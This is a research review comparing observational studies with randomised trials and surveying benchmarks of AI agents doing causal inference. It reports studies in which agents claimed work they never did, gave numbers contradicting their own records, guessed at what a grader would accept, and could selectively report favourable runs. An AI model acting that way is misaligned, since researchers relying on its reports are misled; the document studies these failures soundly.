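*Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 49 studies that imitated specific trials in this way. The studies gave 106 pairs of trial and observational results, 29 of them from RCT-DUPLICATE. Both papers classed a pair as a close imitation if the data recorded the outcome and comparison treatment well and the trial had no features that ordinary care lacks, such as making patients stop their usual medicine on the first day.

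| | Pairs | Correlation between the two results | Difference small enough to be chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCT-DUPLICATE, all | 32 | 0.82 | 75% |
| RCT-DUPLICATE, close imitations | 16 | 0.93 | 88% |
| RCT-DUPLICATE, others | 16 | 0.53 | 69% |
| 2026 review, all | 106 | 0.58 | 79% |
| 2026 review, close imitations | 62 | 0.83 | 87% |

If a trial and its imitation differed only by chance, the last column would be about 95% in every row. It is fairly near 95% for close imitations.

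The figures for RCT-DUPLICATE are a best case, because the team chose trials that claims data could imitate and defined "close" only after seeing the results. The correlation also ranged from 0.44 to 0.86 depending on which one or two trials were left out. The late definition is less of a concern after the 2026 review, where the same criteria separated good agreement from poor in a larger and more varied set.

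Most observational studies do not imitate a particular trial. *Treatment Effects in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies of Pharmacological Interventions* (Salcher-Konrad, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) compared randomised trials with non-randomised studies on 346 questions about drugs, using 2,746 studies that earlier reviewers had pooled. For each question, the odds ratio from the non-randomised studies was divided by the odds ratio from the trials. The average result was 0.95 (95% interval 0.89 to 1.02), so there was no clear bias in either direction.

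Agreement was much worse for individual questions. The two odds ratios differed by a factor of two or more in 35% of cases, and the two kinds of study led to different statistical conclusions in 37.6%. Many of the studies were small, so chance accounts for much of this disagreement. The difference was larger than chance would explain in 15.6% of cases, about three times the 5% expected if both kinds of study measured the same effect without bias. One kind of study showed a clear benefit and the other a clear harm in only four cases. The true rate of disagreement may be higher, because reviewers may have declined to pool studies whose results conflicted.

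### Job training and advertising

In a much older test, the economist Robert LaLonde (1986) replaced the control group of a randomised trial of a job-training programme with people from national surveys, and found that the standard statistical methods mostly failed to recover the trial's result. Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, repeated the exercise with modern methods, including machine learning.

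In the most widely used version of LaLonde's data, the trial found that training raised men's 1978 earnings by $1,794. A raw comparison with men in the Current Population Survey gives a loss of about $8,500, because those men earned far more to begin with. Every modern adjustment method gave a gain, and several came close to $1,794. With a different survey as the comparison group, the estimates ranged from $4 to $2,420. In LaLonde's original sample of men, for whom the trial found a gain of $886, most modern estimates were losses.

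Imbens and Xu also ran a placebo test, which applies the same method to an outcome the treatment could not have affected. They used earnings in 1975, before the training began. Every method produced a large negative estimate of the training's effect on those earnings, even in the dataset where the main estimates had been right. This does not prove that the main estimates were biased, because they adjusted for 1975 earnings and the placebo test could not. But an analyst without the trial's results would have had good reason to distrust the main estimates, even where they were correct.

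*Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) tested agreement with far more data, from 663 advertising experiments on Facebook with a median of about 7.3 million users each. Each experiment measured an advertisement's true effect by withholding it from a random control group. The paper then set the control group aside and compared people who had seen the advertisement with people who could have seen it but had not, as an advertiser without an experiment would have to do. It adjusted for more than 5,000 characteristics of each user by two methods, matching and double machine learning. The latter combines predictions of who sees the advertisement and who responds.

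The table gives the median lift, meaning the percentage by which the advertisement increased each outcome among people who saw it:

| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

The better method overstated the median effect on final steps almost fivefold. An agent relying only on these estimates would recommend a lot of advertising that has little effect.

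### What separates close agreement from poor

Some disagreements arise because the observational study and the trial estimate different effects. RCT-DUPLICATE's worst mismatch was IMPACT, a trial of a treatment for chronic lung disease. The ratio was 0.85 in the trial, a clear benefit, and 1.13 in the claims data, a clear harm. Unlike patients in ordinary care, those entering the trial had to stop their existing medication, which can itself cause a short-term worsening. Heyard and colleagues re-analysed 29 of the project's pairs and, as Wang and colleagues report, traced much of the disagreement to three such differences: stopping earlier treatment, starting treatment in hospital (which claims do not record) and drugs that take a long time to work.

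Starting follow-up at the wrong time can badly bias an observational study. People who begin dialysis late must have survived long enough to begin it, so counting their survival from an earlier date than everyone else's makes waiting look protective. A Swedish registry study that copied the design of a trial of dialysis timing found mortality ratios of 0.96 to 0.97, in line with the trial. Conventional analyses that introduced this kind of survivor bias reversed the association. An agent can avoid the mistake by writing down the trial it would have run, including who enters and when follow-up starts, before it analyzes the data.

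Other disagreements arise because the data do not record why people received the treatment. When emulating three diabetes trials, the RCT-DUPLICATE team had to use an older, much cheaper class of drug in place of the placebo. They expected confounding, because claims data contain little information about income and richer patients can more easily get the newer drug. All three trials found no clear difference in cardiovascular events, with ratios of 1.02, 0.98 and 1.00. The claims analyses wrongly found fewer events with the newer drugs, with ratios of 0.90, 0.89 and 0.81. Their samples were large enough that all three 95% intervals lay entirely below 1.

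Facebook has an extreme form of the same problem. It chooses which advertisement to display through an auction that depends partly on how likely each user is to respond at that moment, and it does not normally keep the records of each auction. Gordon and colleagues therefore consider the failure more of a "data problem" than a "model problem". They cite Tunuguntla (2021), who bought advertising through a purpose-built bidding system, kept the details of every bid, and recovered the result of an experiment. A more capable agent working from Facebook's usual records would still lack the auction details.

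It also matters whether the researchers already knew the answer. Wang and colleagues note that the imitations in their review were done after the trials were published, and that only 17 of the 49 studies had a public protocol. A team that knows the trial's result can adjust its methods until its own result matches, or leave a mismatch unpublished. Everyone who has worked on LaLonde's data since 1999 has been able to look up the experimental estimate of $1,794.

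RCT-DUPLICATE guarded against both risks by registering its plans and reporting all 32 results. It also predicted the results of two trials before they were public, and both predictions agreed with the trials on every measure. But one trial's 95% interval ran from 0.59 to 2.79, so almost any plausible prediction would have fallen inside it.

Results are mixed when the observational study came before the trial. Hemkens and colleagues compared 16 such studies of mortality with the trials that followed and found that the studies overstated the benefit by about 31% on average. Salcher-Konrad and colleagues examined 146 questions on which a non-randomised study preceded the first trial. They found no average bias, but the two kinds of study differed by more than chance would explain in 21% of cases.

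### Testing a method where the answer is known

An agent with a new question has no trial to compare its answer with, but it can test its method on other questions in the same data whose answers it knows. Observational Health Data Sciences and Informatics (OHDSI), an international network that analyses health records, routinely does this with negative controls, which are pairs of treatment and outcome with no causal link.

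*Improving reproducibility by using high-throughput observational studies with empirical calibration* (2018) gives ingrown nails as an example of a negative control for antidepressants, meaning an outcome that nobody believes the drugs cause. If doctors prescribe a particular antidepressant mainly to older people, who get more ingrown nails, the drug and ingrown nails will be associated. That association should disappear if the analysis adjusts properly for confounding. Researchers find candidate controls by searching the medical literature, reports of side effects and product labels for outcomes with no reported link to the drug.

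Empirical calibration uses the controls to correct the result for the question of interest. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* sets out the calculation. Let b be the logarithm of the estimated ratio and s its standard error. The estimates for the negative controls ought to be zero on the log scale, so their average μ and standard deviation σ measure the bias of the method. If the treatment has no effect, b should follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ² + s², and the test statistic is

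z = (b − μ) / √(σ² + s²).

Suppose an agent finds that people who use apps late at night are hospitalized for depression at 1.35 times the rate of other people, after adjusting for everything in the records. The standard error of the log rate ratio, s, is 0.08, so the 95% interval is 1.15 to 1.58. The agent then runs the same analysis on eight conditions that late app use cannot plausibly cause, such as ingrown nails and hernias. These conditions are common enough that chance hardly affects the estimates.

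1. The eight ratios come out at 1.00, 1.05, 1.10, 1.15, 1.20, 1.20, 1.30 and 1.35. All of them should be 1.
2. Their logarithms have an average of 0.151 and a standard deviation of 0.102. The method typically inflates a ratio by about 16%, and the amount varies.
3. The logarithm of 1.35 is 0.300. Subtracting the average bias leaves 0.149, a ratio of 1.16.
4. The new standard error is √(0.102² + 0.08²) = 0.130, so the 95% interval widens to 0.90 to 1.50.

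Calibration raises the p-value from about 0.0002 to about 0.25. More records would shrink s towards zero, but the calibrated standard error cannot fall below σ. Even with unlimited data, the interval would run from 0.95 to 1.42, so the result would still not be statistically significant. Ordinary confidence intervals have no such minimum width, so they can narrow around the wrong value.

Corrections of this size occur in real studies. *Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases* (2026) tested 22 negative controls at a threshold that chance alone would cross about once in 160 tests, and 10 of them crossed it. After calibration none did, which is expected because the same 22 controls had set the correction. It is more informative that none of the eight skin diseases under study remained significantly associated with stress. *Risk of aortic aneurysm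 and dissection following exposure to fluoroquinolones* compared patients with themselves at other times, which removes every confounder that stays constant within a person, but its negative controls still gave average ratios of 1.18 to 1.31 in three databases.

Calibration assumes that the bias for the new question is exchangeable with the biases for the controls, meaning that there is no reason in advance to expect it to be larger or smaller. That is doubtful for app use, because loneliness may cause both late scrolling and depression but have nothing to do with hernias. The eight controls would then understate the bias. Controls may also overstate it. In RCT-DUPLICATE, 6 of the 35 control outcomes came out wrong, but in 5 of those 6 cases the main result agreed well with the trial.

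The interval in the example also assumes that the bias would be the same if app use did have an effect. Checking this requires positive controls, which are pairs with a known effect that is not zero. *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* explains that suitable ones are scarce, so researchers make them by adding cases to the treated group of a negative control. They choose these cases using a model of the recorded characteristics, so the artificial effect cannot reproduce confounding by unrecorded ones.

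### Average reliability and the next question

A good track record is evidence of how often, and by how much, similar methods err on average on similar questions. The theorem concerns the worst case, so no number of successful comparisons changes it. The difference matters in practice even to someone who does not care about worst cases.

Salcher-Konrad and colleagues estimated that, after allowing for chance, the gap between the two kinds of study varies across drug questions with a standard deviation of 0.26 on the log scale. If the gaps are normally distributed on that scale around the average ratio of 0.95, 95% of them lie between 0.57 and 1.58. So although the average bias is about 5%, non-randomised studies of a drug with no effect could make it appear to cut the odds of a bad outcome by 43% or raise them by 58%, however many patients they included. Part of the spread comes from differences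 in patients and doses, but an agent reading only the observational studies cannot tell how much.

This problem is worse when an agent searches for discoveries, because it reports its most impressive results rather than a random selection. Suppose it screens 1,000 useless drugs in a database so large that chance is negligible, with biases that follow the same distribution. The ten most impressive drugs would each appear to cut the odds by at least 48%. An agent that reported only those ten would be presenting large biases as drug effects, even though its method's average bias is just 5%.

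The questions in the track record were also more likely to involve a real effect than many that an agent might test. Trials are expensive, so sponsors mostly test treatments they have good reason to expect will work. Suppose a method detects 80% of real effects and wrongly reports an effect in 15% of the cases where there is none. If half the questions involve a real effect, 84% of its positive findings are correct. If only one question in a hundred does, as might be true when an agent tests every pair of columns in a survey, the same error rates mean that only 5% are correct.

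In all these comparisons between observational studies and experiments, people already knew which variable was the treatment and which was the outcome. In the most successful ones, specialists also chose the confounders. The results therefore support the view that causal conclusions need outside knowledge, but they are not evidence that an agent running the PC algorithm on the same claims data would find the right causal arrows.

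An agent can account for its own searching by calibrating every candidate and then correcting for the number it tried. If late app use were one of 1,000 candidates in the worked example, its ratio would have to reach about 2 to count as significant, compared with 1.35. But that threshold depends on the extreme tail of a bell curve fitted to eight numbers, the largest of which was 1.35. The agent cannot tell from eight controls, or even several hundred, how large a one-in-20,000 bias would be. It could set a firm upper limit on the bias only by assuming one, just as an analyst who relies on strong faithfulness has to assume a value for λ.

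## What AI agents do when given only observational data

Negative controls and careful matching help only if an agent recognises that its data may not be enough to answer a causal question. Researchers have looked for this ability in reports written by agents that search datasets freely, and in exams that include unanswerable questions.

### How accurate the reports are

Kosmos, a system from the company Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a broad research objective and works for up to 12 hours. It alternates between analysing data and searching the literature. An average run executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, took 102 statements from three of its reports and asked scientists to check each one, either by redoing the analysis or by consulting the literature. The scientists judged 79.4% of them accurate:

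| Type of statement | Accurate | Count implied by the percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Summary of the literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Synthesis of the two | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |

Causal conclusions would mostly be syntheses, because they interpret a result using what else is known. With only 19 syntheses, the true accuracy rate could be anywhere from about 34% to 80%.

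Kosmos's most explicit causal claim is that higher blood levels of SOD2, an antioxidant enzyme, may reduce scarring of the heart muscle. It used Mendelian randomisation, which treats genetic variants as a natural experiment because people inherit them more or less at random. Human researchers who analysed the same data by the same method found almost the same effect (−0.258, versus −0.231 from Kosmos), and their list of proteins linked to scarring included 31 of the 32 that Kosmos identified.

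This agreement shows that Kosmos did the analysis competently. It does not test the method's causal assumption that the variants affect the heart only through SOD2. The researchers had also told Kosmos which software packages to use, so the choice of method was theirs. Kosmos then proposed that one variant disrupts a site where a small RNA molecule binds, but databases of predicted binding sites list none at that position. Laboratory tests of the proposed mechanism were underway in November 2025.

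Mendelian randomisation is easy to automate, and *Journal of Global Health's Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories* cites warnings about a rapid increase in low-quality papers that use it. These papers link genetic variants to an outcome without explaining the biology or considering other causal evidence.

A stricter audit from October 2026 found that agents often misreport their own work. *Into the Unknown* (2026) asked nine agents to write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, in fields such as plasma physics and computational chemistry. None of the 135 follow-ups met all the conditions that the scientists had set, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they claimed work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's records. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) explains that failing one criterion was enough to fail the check, so this figure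 is not comparable with the 79.4% for individual statements. A language model, GPT-6 Astra, graded each paper four times.

These papers mostly studied computational work, not causal inference from observational data. But a reader who judges a causal claim by its robustness checks needs to know that the agent ran them.

Agents can be good at correcting themselves when a claim is easy to test. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) summarises an experiment in which agents shared studies and reviewed one another's work for twelve weeks. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. Of the 62 agents in the first laboratory, 20 publicly corrected claims in their own studies before publishing them. Most of the studies trained or probed small language models, so anyone could check a result by running the code. Rerunning the code behind a causal claim based on a survey only reproduces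 the correlation, without testing whether it is causal.

### Choosing a causal method

Older models sometimes ignored the data. In *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models invented data about a drink. They varied whether the data showed the drink to be good or bad for people's health, and whether it was called HealthPlus or UltraSugar, which made four cases. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged HealthPlus beneficial and UltraSugar harmful regardless of the data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the drink beneficial in all four cases. Each model was therefore right in two of the four cases, no better than guessing.

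The same work introduced CausalPitfalls, a set of 75 questions about common mistakes in causal inference, and tested ten models on it. Scores rose substantially when the models wrote and ran code instead of answering directly from the raw data.

An agent that can run code must still choose which analysis to run. *CauSciBench*, published in 2026, tested seven models on more than 300 causal questions from published studies, textbooks and simulations. The models did worse on real datasets than on artificial ones. Their main weakness was choosing a method, and they often defaulted to methods that measure correlation.

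*CausalVerify* (2026) estimated how much the choice of design matters. In September 2026, nine models passed its joint check of their causal analyses in 15.0% of eligible runs. When given the correct design, they passed in 51.5%, so the choice of design accounted for much of the failure, but not all of it.

One remedy is to limit the model's choice of method. *Causal AI Scientist* guides a model through a decision tree of causal methods and tests the chosen method's assumptions where the data allow. On CauSciBench, it had the best average performance across model families, including GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, although some frontier models also did very well with other prompts.

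### Questions with no answer in the data

An agent that always gives an estimate can do well on a benchmark where the correct answer is always an estimate. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) therefore includes questions whose correct answer is that the effect is not identifiable. For each scene, a program draws a causal graph and generates data from it, and a language model writes a story describing the graph, including any hidden variables. An agent receives the story and the data, can run code, and must answer or decline. Because the graph is known, an algorithm can determine which effects are identifiable, and grading needs no human or AI judge.

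In one scene, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation increases soil erosion. The permeability of the subsoil affects both irrigation and erosion but is not in the data. The subsidy is an instrument, meaning a variable that influences the treatment (irrigation) but has no other connection with the outcome (erosion). Most agents wrongly concluded that the subsidy was enough to identify the average effect of irrigation on erosion.

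An instrument may not be enough to find an average effect. In an invented example, half of new phones, chosen at random, block social apps at night by default. Of the people who buy the phones, 20% keep whatever setting they get, 30% use the apps at night regardless, and 50% never do. The block reduces late app use by 20 percentage points and low mood by 6. Among people who keep the default, late app use must therefore raise the rate of low mood by 6/20, or 30 points. But the data don't show its effect on the other 80%, whose behaviour is the same with either setting. The average effect across all buyers would be 6 points if late app use had no effect on that 80%, and 30 points if it affected everyone equally.

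An agent could get a single answer by assuming that the effect is the same for everyone. In the irrigation scene, Claude Opus 4.8 assumed linearity, which was not given in the story. Kimi K2.6 worked out that the subsidy identifies a different average from the one in the question, then guessed that the grader would accept that one.

Leban and colleagues ran twelve agents three times each on a realistic exam of 100 questions and a hard exam of 200. The table shows how often eight of them made the wrong decision about whether to answer, as a percentage of the questions on which the effect was not identifiable or the agent declined:

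| Agent | Answered wrongly, realistic exam | Answered wrongly, hard exam | Declined wrongly, hard exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.8% | 10.5% | 16.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.9% | 14.7% | 1.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.6% | 30.8% | 12.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 63.6% | 47.5% | 4.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41.7% | 18.1% | 7.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 48.0% | 8.8% | 8.2% |
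| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.8% | 48.3% | 3.4% |

GPT-6 Astra was close to perfect and much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.5. But Kimi K3 answered unanswerable questions more often than the older Kimi K2.6 on both exams. The realistic exam had only 16 questions that agents should have declined, so small differences there mean little.

Some agents were worse at deciding when to decline a question if it asked for the size of an effect. On the hard exam, Claude Opus 4.8 decided correctly in 87.5% of tasks that asked whether or how an effect could be identified, but in only 45.2% of tasks that asked for an estimate. Gemini 3.1 Pro decided correctly in 79.2% and 35.9% respectively. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash showed no such drop. Research agents are usually asked for estimates, so an agent that answers textbook questions about identification well may be less careful in practice than those answers suggest.

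Leban and colleagues read 756 records of wrong decisions by eight leading agents. In 61% of them, the error was already in the agent's first causal plan, which typically proposed using an instrumental variable.

Agents can also be too quick to decline to estimate an effect. Suppose an unrecorded trait affects both late app use and mood, but app use affects mood only by disrupting sleep, and nothing else confounds either step. The effect is then identifiable, because an agent can estimate how app use affects sleep, then how sleep affects mood among people with the same app use, and combine the two estimates. The hard exam had 30 questions with this structure, known as a front door. GPT-6 Astra passed 86.7% of those that called for a right-or-wrong answer and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 83.3%, but the average across all twelve agents was 40.8%. Agents that failed tended to notice the hidden common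 cause and conclude that the effect could not be estimated.

Unlike the models that judged a drink by its name, these agents gave stable results when Leban and colleagues changed only the stories and variable names. But the exams are easier than real research because the story describes every arrow and every hidden variable. All twelve agents reconstructed the graphs almost perfectly. An agent with a health survey has to decide for itself what might be missing. GPT-6 Astra's result shows that it can work out what follows from a known graph, but leaves open whether it would suspect an unmentioned confounder. The exams also do not test the problem in the 2003 theorem, which can arise even when an effect is identifiable.

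### Making an agent commit to a protocol

If the error is usually in the first plan, it may help to have another agent attack the plan before anyone analyses the data. Girshovitz, Zeltzer and Gilad-Bachrach (2026), in *Automated Synthesis and Adversarial Validation of Executable Causal Research Pipelines*, tested a system that does this, called ARA, in July 2026. It works as follows:

1. One agent proposes a protocol, which names the effect to estimate, the method and the assumptions. A second agent challenges it for at least two rounds. Both run on versions of GPT-5.2.
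2. The system generates artificial data with the same columns as the real data. The assumptions hold in one version, and up to three other versions each violate one.
3. Claude Opus 4.6 writes the analysis code without seeing the true effects in the artificial data.
4. The code has to recover the known effect and detect the planted violations. Other agents audit and repair it for up to 12 rounds.
5. The last version of the code runs on the real data, even if it never passed.

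The test used 33 cases from a benchmark that Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis (2026) describe in *CausalReasoningBenchmark*. It consists of 174 causal questions about real datasets from published papers and textbooks. Each case had a precise version and a vague one that left out hints about the method. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 also wrote a single script directly from each question:

| | Precise question, direct | Precise question, ARA | Vague question, direct | Vague question, ARA |
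|---|---|---|---|---|
| No usable result from the script | 7 of 33 | 9 of 33 | 5 of 33 | 11 of 33 |
| No confidence interval | 7 of 33 | 11 of 33 | 5 of 33 | 13 of 33 |
| Average cost per run | $0.15 | $12.83 | $0.14 | $11.94 |

ARA was not consistently more accurate than the direct scripts. Its estimates were closer to the published ones on precise questions, with a scaled error of 29.9% compared with 39.3%, but the direct scripts were closer on vague questions. ARA picked out the correct treatment variable more often when the question was vague (83% against 75%), but was worse at identifying the exact causal quantity. Only one confidence interval from the direct scripts, and none from ARA, lay on the opposite side of zero from the published interval, which is too few to show a difference.

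The two approaches differed more clearly in how they failed. ARA often reported that the data lacked something the method needed, such as an instrument or a covariate, or that a diagnostic had failed. Sometimes it downgraded a causal claim to a description of an association. A direct script could return an estimate without reporting any of these problems.

This is a promising change, but the study does not show that the warnings were right. Girshovitz and colleagues say that experts would need to review them. The benchmark treats the published estimate as correct, so it counts a justified refusal as a failure. A system that raised objections at random might also look equally cautious. A missing interval is not always a sign of caution either. Of ARA's 24 missing intervals, 20 came from scripts that produced no usable result, although in several failures the system had also reported that a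 required variable was unavailable. Running ARA on the CausalDS exams would show how often it objects when it should.

In *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (2026), which used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a critic agent drew on statistical diagnostics to review 231 completed estimates of known effects. The 192 it rated satisfactory had smaller errors and better-calibrated intervals than the 39 it rejected.

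Such a critic can catch visible problems, for instance when the treated and untreated groups have too little in common to compare. But it would give the same grade to two populations that produce identical data, like the pairs in the proof of Theorem 1. The paper also scores the agent on LaLonde's job-training data, whose published answer a language model may have memorised.

### One dataset, several answers

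The same agent can reach different conclusions from the same data without being asked to. In one CausalDS scene, a confounder almost completely determined who received the treatment. Everyone was treated at one end of its range and nobody at the other, so any estimate had to extrapolate beyond the comparisons in the data. The true effect was 0.42, but Claude Opus 4.8 estimated it at 0.41, 0.20 and 0.82 in three runs because it adjusted for the confounder differently each time. The intervals from six of the twelve agents switched between good and very poor from run to run.

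A reader normally sees only one run of an analysis. If an agent had repeated this one and reported only the largest estimate, it would have doubled the apparent effect without fabricating anything.

Selection of this kind is already a problem in research on public health data. NHANES, a US health and nutrition survey, recruits about 10,000 people every two years, and anyone can download its data directly into analysis software. In *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) found 341 papers that each linked a single factor in NHANES to a health condition. An average of 4 appeared each year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 by early October 2024. The researchers suspect that AI tools and paper mills, which sell manuscripts to clients, contributed to this increase, but they did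 not establish how any particular paper was written.

Depression was the most studied condition, with 28 papers. Each reported a statistically significant link, but only 13 links remained significant after Suchak and colleagues corrected for 28 tests. The link with vitamin D was among those that lost significance, as its p-value rose from 0.032 to 0.153.

Many papers also used only part of the data. Of 14 papers on one index of inflammation, 10 left out available years. Two of them linked the index to diabetes, one using data from 2003 to 2018 and the other from 2017 to 2020, although the survey had the necessary data from 1999 to 2020. Authors can also swap cause and effect to get a second paper from the same variables. One paper in the collection treated C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, as a predictor of gum disease, while another treated it as an outcome of people's health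 habits.

Exact repetition has grown too. *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, a follow-up from December 2025, found 411 NHANES papers that examined the same exposure and outcome as at least one other paper. The number of these papers rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled.

An agent can search for associations much faster than human researchers can. A recent NHANES survey had over 700 variables, which form about 245,000 pairs. If an agent tested 1,000 unassociated pairs at the 5% significance level, about 50 would pass by chance. A stricter threshold would remove most of those.

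Confounding is harder to remove. Suppose none of the 1,000 pairs has a causal link, but confounding produces correlations that vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05. With 10,000 people, about 700 of the pairs would pass the 5% test, and about 430 would still pass after the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. These correlations are real, so correcting for the number of tests cannot remove them, and more of them would pass with a larger sample.

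Language models may also favour positive findings when they choose what to investigate. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports an evaluation in which 6,749 scientists judged ideas that models had generated from the scientists' own papers. No model spontaneously proposed that an effect was absent, while human researchers did so more freely. In 39 million papers from 2010 to 2025, claims of no effect became much rarer after ChatGPT's release, although the timing does not prove that ChatGPT was the cause.

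If an agent publishes only the links that pass its tests, readers cannot tell whether 50 findings came from 60 tests or from 1,000. At a 5% significance threshold, chance would explain about three of the findings if there were 60 tests, but could explain all 50 if there were 1,000.

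## Whether AI agents learn more when they can intervene

An agent that can run experiments can test which of its correlations are causal. But it has to choose useful experiments and interpret the results correctly, and language models have often failed to use experiments to improve their causal graphs.

Suppose an agent can afford one trial to find out whether broken sleep lowers mood or low mood breaks sleep, and gets the answer wrong. There are three possible explanations:

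- **The experiments were uninformative.** With only ten volunteers, no trial would have settled the question.
- **The agent chose badly.** It randomised something that affects neither sleep nor mood.
- **The agent misread the outcome.** It randomised sleep, mood changed, and it still reported that low mood breaks sleep.

An agent that can intervene may still fail to find the right answer because the available experiments aren't informative enough, because it chooses experiments badly, or because it misreads the results. Researchers can test for each problem. If a good algorithm with the same budget finds the answer, the available experiments were informative enough. If the agent does better when given well-chosen experiments, it had been choosing badly. If a good algorithm finds the answer in the agent's own results, the agent misread them.

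### Correct predictions from incomplete graphs

*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) puts agents in a simulated laboratory. In each episode, a hidden, randomly drawn causal model links a crystal's resonance frequency and properties such as temperature and radiation, with three to seven variables in all. The agent receives earlier measurements, can adjust one crystal's properties, and must predict the frequency of another crystal from its visible properties. Because the model is random, the agent cannot rely on what it has read about crystals. A simulator calculates the results of its experiments, whereas in A-CBO a language model answered its own experimental questions.

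The agent also records its current causal graph at every step. Yang and colleagues score the graph by F1, which combines two measures:

- Precision is the share of the reported arrows that are correct.
- Recall is the share of the true arrows that the agent reported.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If a graph has nine arrows and an agent reports three of them and no others, its precision is 1, its recall is 0.33 and its F1 is 0.5. GPT-5.2, set to high reasoning effort, had these results on six-variable graphs, which average about nine arrows:

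| Earlier measurements | Interventions | Correct predictions | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 92% | 1.000 | 0.316 | 0.471 |
| 5 | 5 | 74% | 0.882 | 0.763 | 0.793 |
| 5 | 20 | 80% | 0.889 | 0.778 | 0.799 |
| 0 | 20 | 82% | 0.333 | 0.304 | 0.311 |

Without interventions, every arrow that GPT-5.2 reported was correct. It found all the arrows into frequency but missed most of the others. The arrows it found were enough to predict frequency, which depends only on its direct causes, and the agent could see their values. If frequency equals 20 plus twice the temperature, an agent can predict it without knowing that radiation raises temperature. It would need that missing arrow to work out how changing the radiation would affect frequency.

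Interventions supplied many of the missing arrows because they reveal causal directions that correlations alone don't determine. Five measurements and five interventions gave a much better graph than 20 measurements, so the improvement came from the kind of data, not the amount. Another 15 interventions barely improved the graph.

Interventions alone were much less useful. Yang and colleagues suggest that agents need observations first to narrow down the possible graphs. One difficulty is that a single intervention reveals only a total effect. If raising radiation changes both temperature and frequency, radiation might affect frequency directly, through temperature, or in both ways.

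A second intervention, on temperature, would resolve this. The basic version of CausaLab has linear effects and no noise, so an agent that can shift every property can work out the whole graph by algebra after shifting each one once. Twenty interventions on a six-variable graph should therefore be more than enough. On four-variable graphs, GPT-5.2's F1 was lower with 12 interventions (0.222) than with three (0.317). A lack of information probably doesn't explain either result.

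The agent's record-keeping may be part of the problem. In those four-variable runs, GPT-5.2 predicted 98% to 100% of the frequencies correctly, although the equations it recorded were mostly incomplete or wrong. It had probably found working equations that it didn't record, so the F1 scores for interventions alone may understate what it worked out.

### When somebody else chooses the experiments

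Yang and colleagues also gave a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, a ready-made series of interventions that efficiently narrows down the possible graphs. On four-variable graphs, the share of its predictions that were correct rose from 48% to 90%, but its F1 fell from 0.793 to 0.728. On six-variable graphs, the share of correct predictions rose from 24% to 44%, while F1 fell from 0.628 to 0.574.

Poor choices therefore explain many of the wrong predictions but not the errors in the graphs. Yang and colleagues conclude that agents learn more about structure from experiments they choose themselves. Another possibility is that an agent revises its recorded graph after each experiment it runs, but has less occasion to do so when it is given the results.

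Agents also stopped too early, leaving about half of the intervention budget unused in both successful and failed runs. In failed runs, the final hypothesis often contradicted measurements the agent had already collected. Asking GPT-5-mini to check its hypothesis against those measurements before answering raised its correct predictions on four-variable graphs from 48% to 60%. That is about six more graphs out of 50, so the gain needs replication, but the check takes little extra work. It cannot catch a wrong graph that fits the data as well as the correct one.

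CausaLab is a small, artificial test. Even so, GPT-5.2's prediction accuracy fell from 100% with three variables to 64% with seven, under the standard budget of two measurements and four interventions per property.

### A fixed budget and a classical rival

*Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, September 2026) compares two language models with the PC algorithm. Its puzzles have four to seven variables, linear effects, normally distributed noise and no hidden confounders. An agent sees 15 to 50 rows of observational data and can then set one variable at a time, getting 10 to 25 new rows from each intervention. It is allowed the smallest number of interventions that could determine the direction of every causal link, plus at most two more. The benchmark excludes any puzzle in which a relevant partial correlation is below 0.1, so the near-cancellations behind the 2003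 theorem do not arise.

An agent can use the independences in passive data to learn the direction of only those arrows that every graph in a Markov equivalence class shares. It has to intervene to find the direction of the rest.

An agent might exceed this ceiling. The benchmark lists a single noise variance for each difficulty level. If every variable in a puzzle has that noise variance, an agent could get some directions right by guessing that variables with a wider spread come later in the causal order, as in the equal-variance method that Ni reviews.

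The table shows average scores for arrows with the correct direction:

| Method | F1, observation only | F1, with interventions | Precision, with interventions | Recall, with interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC plus a simple rule | 13.6% | 42.7% | 66.9% | 32.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.1% | 31.7% | 35.0% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.6% | 22.9% | 36.3% | 19.3% |
| Random graphs, no data | – | 23.6% | 35.0% | 25.0% |

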